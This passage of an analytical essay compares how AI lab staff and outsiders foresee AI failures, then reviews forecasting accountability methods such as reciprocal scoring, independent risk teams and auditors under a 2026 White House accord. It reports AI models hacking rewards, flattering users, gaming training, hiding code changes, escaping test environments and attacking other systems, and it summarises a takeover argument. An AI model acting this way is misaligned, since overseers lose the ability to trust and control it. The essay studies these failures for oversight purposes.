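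"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, which is a harmful side effect, or close its eyes so that it could not see any mess, which is reward hacking. Both are close to what happened later. Claude did things on other people's websites that nobody had asked for, and GPT-4o learned to win approval instead of being useful. The other three problems were how people could supervise a system when checking all its work would take too long, how it could explore safely, and how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

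"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared nine years before the GPT-4o update, so it is one of the few long-range lists of AI failures that we can already compare with events. But it gave no probabilities, and its categories were broad. "Negative side effects", for example, could cover almost anything an AI system does wrong. A stricter test is whether a reader would have known from an entry what to measure. The paper does fairly well on that test for reward hacking and less well for side effects. It contains little about people who ask a chatbot for advice about their lives.

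"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that lab researchers can imagine serious failures, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of being accountable for delivering products. In 2016 OpenAI was a small non-profit with no chatbot to sell, and Google's research groups published many papers with no direct connection to a product. Researchers at both labs may have been as free to speculate as academics were.

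The following year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind saw a small version of the problem. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of its attempts looked better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be holding the object.

Ajeya Cotra developed this worry much further in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra argued that if people reward a model whenever its work looks good to them, the model will learn to do whatever earns high ratings, including misleading its raters. At the time she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that had no model to release but had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Her essay describes the GPT-4o failure better than the 2016 paper does, but it came six years later. Most of it concerns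 a much worse outcome, in which capable models take control from humans, and a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence about whether she was right about that.

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group independent of the labs. The essay predicted the general progress of chatbots well, but among possible harms it gave most attention to propaganda and censorship, which have little to do with the three failures here. Kokotajlo did not set out to list every way a model could misbehave, so it would be unfair to infer from the omissions that he hadn't thought of them.

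Outsiders have a stronger claim to have first identified the danger of AI escaping its restrictions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed keeping an advanced AI in isolation and why that might not work. Sycophancy in language models, however, became a research topic largely through work at Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues there, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. The paper appeared about 18 months before OpenAI released its update and described the main danger of training on users' ratings.

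This history does not favour either side much. People moved between the groups and read one another's work, so an idea that appears first in a lab's paper may have come from an outsider's blog, or the reverse. Sharma's study came from a competitor of OpenAI, and researchers may find it easier to write about a weakness their competitors share.

Researchers who write such papers also rarely decide on launches. At OpenAI in 2025, some researchers studied emotional reliance while others ran the tests a model had to pass. Accountability for delivery could narrow what a company tests without narrowing what its researchers imagine. A survey of all of a lab's staff might turn up many failure modes, most of which had no effect on the next release.

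### Hindsight

Once a failure has happened, earlier warnings are easy to find and look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was.

Suppose, for example, that one in ten OpenAI updates has a serious problem, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. After such a comment, the chance of a serious problem is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. That might be enough to justify a delay, but it is a much weaker warning than the comment seems in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year and has not said how often testers had similar doubts about the ones that went well.

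OpenAI's accounts of the escape it disclosed in July show how hard it is to judge whether staff missed a warning. The company wrote in a summary that some early signals "should" have led it to respond sooner, but in the full technical report it wrote that they "could" have. "Should" suggests that staff made a mistake at the time, while "could" means only that a faster response was possible.

Companies also have mixed motives when they explain a failure. They look less careless if nobody could have foreseen the problem, but more thoughtful if staff had already discussed it, though that raises the question of why they did nothing. System cards are better evidence than later explanations because a lab can't add a failure to an old card without somebody noticing. OpenAI's statement that it had discussed sycophancy for a while is harder to check, though the Model Spec supports it.

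Even a document with a known date can mislead readers about what a lab foresaw if its categories were chosen for another purpose. In its pilot risk report, for example, Anthropic (2025) named sycophancy as a form of misalignment but left it out of the analysis because the report covered only sabotage. A reader who looked only at the dangers the company analysed would wrongly conclude that its staff had missed sycophancy.

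Researchers can make vague entries more useful by finding specific examples. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published case studies, written with outside researchers, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The aim was to turn abstract threats into behaviour developers could measure. A later incident that matched one of these examples would be much better evidence of foresight than one that only fell under "misalignment".

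### Failures that never happened

Records of failures leave out the ones that staff foresaw and prevented. Suppose a model could fail in 20 ways, and staff think of 16 of them. Their precautions prevent 12 of those, so four foreseen failures occur along with the four that nobody thought of. An outsider who studied the eight failures would conclude that staff had foreseen half of the possible failures, when they had foreseen 80%.

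On that reasoning, it counts in the labs' favour that someone had listed all three failures here. But with only three cases, the true share of failures that nobody had listed could be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, because a lab is more likely to notice and report a failure that it already has a name for.

Anthropic has described some problems that it caught early. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it had been creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in over 10% of the tasks.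 Reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, much as OpenAI had set aside its testers' doubts.

To test these precautions, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Anthropic concluded that the precautions were a major reason for the difference, and suspected that they had prevented more serious incidents.

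The experiment is the best available evidence of a foreseen failure that didn't happen, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of the precautions. Anthropic trained the experimental model only on tasks it knew to be flawed, whereas a model trained without any checks would have trained mostly on sound tasks. Anthropic also designed the experiment and judged its own precautions.

OpenAI caught some problems by giving staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened and added safeguards. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. Staff could stop these failures from reaching the public without having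 to foresee them. This approach works only for failures that show up early and do little harm the first time, which is not true of the catastrophes that long-range forecasts are about.

To compare how well lab staff and outsiders imagine what could go wrong, researchers would need lists of possible failures that both groups wrote at the same time and in similar detail. They would also need to know which of the listed failures never occurred because somebody prevented them. A lab could work out much of that from its old test plans and training records, but outsiders usually hear about a failure only after it has happened.

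## How can forecasters be held to account without biasing them?

A lab that wants honest forecasts of long-range risk can keep its staff accountable while changing what they answer for and who judges them. Nobody has tested such changes on long-range forecasts at a frontier lab, so the evidence comes from shorter forecasts and other organisations.

### Separating forecasts from decisions

A lab could have a team with no say over releases estimate the risks, while executives decide how much risk to accept. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that intelligence agencies separate judgements of probability from judgements about which mistakes are worse. If a lab's rule is to delay any model with more than a 2% chance of causing serious harm, a product manager who thinks the chance is 3% can report 1.9% to keep the launch date. A forecaster who gains nothing from the launch has less reason to understate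 the risk.

Experience in other fields gives this arrangement some support. NASA's separate software testers kept up their standards. In Chile, independent panels supply key budget assumptions, and the government avoided the optimism that other governments showed during booms.

The main drawback is losing inside knowledge. In the invented example below, insiders know a model well but understate each risk by four percentage points, while outsiders are right on average but less precise. The last two columns show how much each group's errors add to the expected Brier score.

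| Forecasters | Bias | Scatter (standard deviation) | Added by one forecaster | Added by the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | −4 points | 2 points | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Outsiders | None | 5 points | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |

One insider is slightly more accurate than one outsider, but the average of ten outsiders' forecasts is much more accurate than the average of ten insiders', because averaging removes most of the random error but none of the insiders' shared bias. This holds only if the outsiders' errors are independent. If they all lack the same crucial test result, they will share a bias too.

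The lab could give the separate team all its confidential data, but wider access makes leaks more likely. Tetlock and Mellers describe how American intelligence agencies shared more information after the September 2001 attacks so that analysts could connect scattered evidence. In 2010 a soldier at a remote outpost copied thousands of confidential documents from a shared network and leaked them. Critics had initially faulted the CIA for staying off that network.

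Executives could also pressure a separate team by asking it to revisit estimates they dislike. Tetlock and Mellers point out that such requests are often legitimate and hard to distinguish from attempts to get a convenient answer. A lab could record the team's estimates before and after each request. If executives only wanted better analysis, the changes should average about zero over time, so a persistent fall in the estimates would suggest pressure.

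A team accountable only for risk may also become too alarmed, because its members will be blamed for a disaster they missed but not for a product the company delayed unnecessarily. To counter this kind of one-sidedness, Tetlock and Mellers propose adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree choose tests together and accept in advance that the results could change their minds. Before an evaluation, a lab's product and risk staff could agree on which results would raise or lower their estimates.

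### Questions that resolve within months

For such a collaboration, staff need questions that will soon have answers and that bear on the long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions like these in its project with 11 AI sceptics and 11 people worried about AI.

A question is useful if its answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. To estimate how useful it is, researchers can ask each person how likely the event in the question is, and what their risk estimate would be if it did or did not happen. The average size of the change, weighted by the chance of each answer, measures how much the person expects to learn.

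A dramatic question can score badly on this measure. The sceptics would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found that AI models could survive on their own, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. The table compares this question with an invented one about a less alarming but more likely event.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average change (percentage points) |
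|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's finding | 1% | 1% | 0.091% | 0.018 |
| Invented question | 30% | 0.2% | 0.057% | 0.060 |

The risks in the two middle columns, weighted by their chances, must average 0.1% for the estimates to be consistent, and I used this to calculate the figures for "no". The sceptics would learn over three times as much on average from the invented question, although no answer to it would raise their estimate above 0.2%.

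A question can also be informative without reducing disagreement. If the answer would double both sides' estimates, they would disagree as much as before. To bring the two sides closer, researchers need questions on which they expect different answers or would draw different conclusions from the same answer.

A lab could choose questions about its own work, such as whether an AI agent will evade monitoring in a planned test or whether outside testers will find a serious flaw before the end of the quarter. Suppose each problem has a 40% chance of occurring, but staff facing a launch deadline put the chance at 25%. If the questions were independent, the lab would need about 43 of them for the gap between the average forecast and the actual rate of problems to reach two standard errors. It would need about 171 to reach the same threshold by comparing the staff's Brier scores with those of a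 forecaster who gave the true 40%. A lab that wants to detect a shared bias should therefore check calibration before comparing Brier scores.

Finding such a bias would be direct evidence that staff underrate problems in their own products. It would be weaker evidence that they underrate the risk of catastrophes decades away, because forecasters' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not related to their views on long-range risk.

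The Forecasting Research Institute can repeat that comparison when more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will barely favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. The answer also depends on one person's opinion, so it is a less reliable indicator than a measured result.

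Staff may be able to influence the answers to questions about their own work. An engineer who has forecast that a test will find no problems might design an easy test. Different people should therefore make the forecast, run the test and judge the result. The lab could also score how staff reached their forecasts, since judging forecasters on both their reasoning and their accuracy worked about as well as judging accuracy alone in the ten-month tournament. But staff get no credit from either score for thinking of a danger nobody has asked about, so the lab would still need something like a premortem to find missing questions.

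Measuring forecasters' skill may also take more questions than a lab can supply. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters when organisers can't wait years for answers or ask more than 100 questions that resolve soon. They consider past accuracy, behaviour, disposition and intersubjective measures, which compare forecasters' judgements with one another.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

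The best-known intersubjective method is reciprocal scoring, proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) for questions that nobody can settle in time to reward the forecasters. The organisers recruit people with good track records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each person for making a forecast close to the other group's median.

For example, three people in group A might put the chance of some disaster at 2%, 5% and 12%, and three in group B might put it at 4%, 6% and 15%. The medians are 5% and 6%. If the organisers set each person's penalty as the squared distance from the other group's median, the group A member who said 5% is one percentage point away and gets a penalty of 1, while the one who said 12% is six points away and gets a penalty of 36.

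The organisers can calculate these penalties the same day because they don't need to know whether the disaster happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that forecasters would still try to find the right answer because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could also settle on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree on any of these, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if one is known to work hard whatever the others do, the others must work hard too to match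 that person's answer. The method therefore depends on including forecasters whom everyone expects to be conscientious.

It also works only if those forecasters don't share a mistake. If the true chance of the disaster in the first example were 15%, the one person who got it right would receive a penalty of 100, the largest of all six. Lab employees who all underestimated a risk could reward one another for years, as could critics who all exaggerated it.

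Insiders' private knowledge creates a similar problem. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster who cares about the truth and the prize gives a weighted average of their own best estimate and the forecast they expect from others. Suppose an employee has seen an alarming test result and believes the risk is 10%, but expects everyone else to say 2%. If the employee cares equally about the truth and the prize, they would forecast 6%. If they care three times as much about the prize, they would forecast 4%. A larger prize may make people work harder, but it also gives an informed minority more reason to conform.

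Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If one team finds a fact, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That may work for an obscure article, but outsiders won't find a test result that a lab keeps secret, however many of them there are. Both groups would need to include people with access to it.

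### How well reciprocal scoring worked

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which totalled 1,284 people after the inattentive were excluded. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win the same prizes in a lottery. The researchers also asked 17 superforecasters the same questions.

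The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate people raised its average.

| Basis for prizes | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the actual result | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
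| Closeness to the actual result (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

People scored against superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were about as accurate as people scored against reality, and both groups were significantly more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which also accounted for how wide a range of outcomes people considered likely, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

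The experiment is also better evidence than the ten-month tournament that accountability for accuracy can improve forecasts, because it assigned accountability at random and nobody learned any results before answering. The prospect of a score and a prize was enough to improve forecasts modestly.

However, participants predicted events less than four weeks away and had no stake in the answers. They also had good reason to expect the superforecasters to be accurate. No group has a comparable record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so forecasters have less reason to expect another group's median to be close to the truth.

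In a second study, two teams of a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various government policies. The difference between the two estimates gave the effect of each policy. The researchers told forecasters to assume that each policy began immediately and that nothing else had changed. Otherwise, a forecast of deaths under a mask requirement could have been misleading, because a government is more likely to require masks in a severe epidemic.

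A lab that asks staff to forecast the risk "if we delay this model" could make the same mistake, since a delay would suggest that someone had found a problem. The lab should ask them to assume an immediate delay for no special reason, and compare that forecast with one that assumes an immediate release.

Karger and colleagues report that the COVID-19 teams converged on policy recommendations that held up well in hindsight. Their agreement alone proves little, because the method rewards agreement. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from such methods may be modest and may not extend beyond one to five years. Most long-range risk forecasts cover longer periods.

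### A dispute over what forecasters meant

Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose a scenario of rapid AI progress. Their average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of that scenario.

A reader raised two objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) and the discussion around it. The first was that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so they might choose rapid progress even if some of its details had not come true. The second was that an expected vote share is different from a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

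The second objection is more serious, because we can't work out from the panel's answers what probability each person had in mind. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. That expert predicts an average share of 23%. Another expert thinks rapid progress is twice as likely, at 50%, but expects only 40% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 6% if it doesn't, and so also predicts 23%.

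After the institute corrected the wording in November 2025, the question was still a reasonable way to settle a forecast with no objective answer. A lab using reciprocal scoring could avoid the confusion by asking each person for their own probability, which it would keep private and not score, and for a prediction of the other group's median. A large gap between the two would also reveal people who disagree with their colleagues but don't expect to persuade them.

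Labs also need to choose the question format carefully, because it can affect the answers. In the same post, people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered as a percentage. When they answered as a one-in-something chance, after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. If a lab changed the format between surveys, it could easily mistake the effect for a change of opinion. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't correct this error, because the format would influence both groups.

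### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check whether a lab's published estimates match what its staff believe in private. METR found that the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less certain than the public one. The auditor needs access to both versions and freedom to report what it finds.

In September 2026, the chief executives or other leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to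 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to the following dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

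The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also concern controls on models, so an auditor could do everything the accord describes without examining any long-range forecasts.

The auditors will report to the board committee, which is better than reporting to a manager responsible for a launch, but the committee is still part of the company, and the company chooses the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to judge controls it had helped design, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the concern fits the experiment in which auditors were more likely to approve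 a company's accounts when they imagined the company had hired them.

The timetable could make this worse. Companies have agreed to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so they may be tempted to ask the auditors to help write the standards. The auditors would later have to judge whether standards they had helped write were good enough.

Even honest auditors can give a misleading result if the company chooses among them. Suppose five auditors estimate a risk whose true probability is 10%, and their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the company can predict their estimates and hires the auditor with the lowest, it will get an estimate of about 6.5% on average. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their business ties, explain their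 methods and submit to independent checks, but these steps would not remove the bias from choosing the most optimistic auditor.

The government's own expectations may also influence what companies and auditors report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." People who know their audience wants optimism have a reason to supply it. By August, the White House had also completed a separate voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained or who had seen it, so outsiders could not tell whether it involved looking beyond companies' current models.

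The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the version the European Commission published in July 2025 must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

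This is mostly process accountability, since the code contains no reward for accurate estimates. The estimates also concern when models will become dangerous, not how likely they are to cause a disaster. Companies might be tempted to give a late date to postpone expensive safeguards, or an early one to impress investors. Regulators could make either bias easier to detect by asking for the probability of reaching a new tier by the end of each half-year. Over three years, that would produce 24 checkable forecasts across four kinds of risk. These forecasts would be far from independent, because one advance in AI could push a model into several higher tiers at once.
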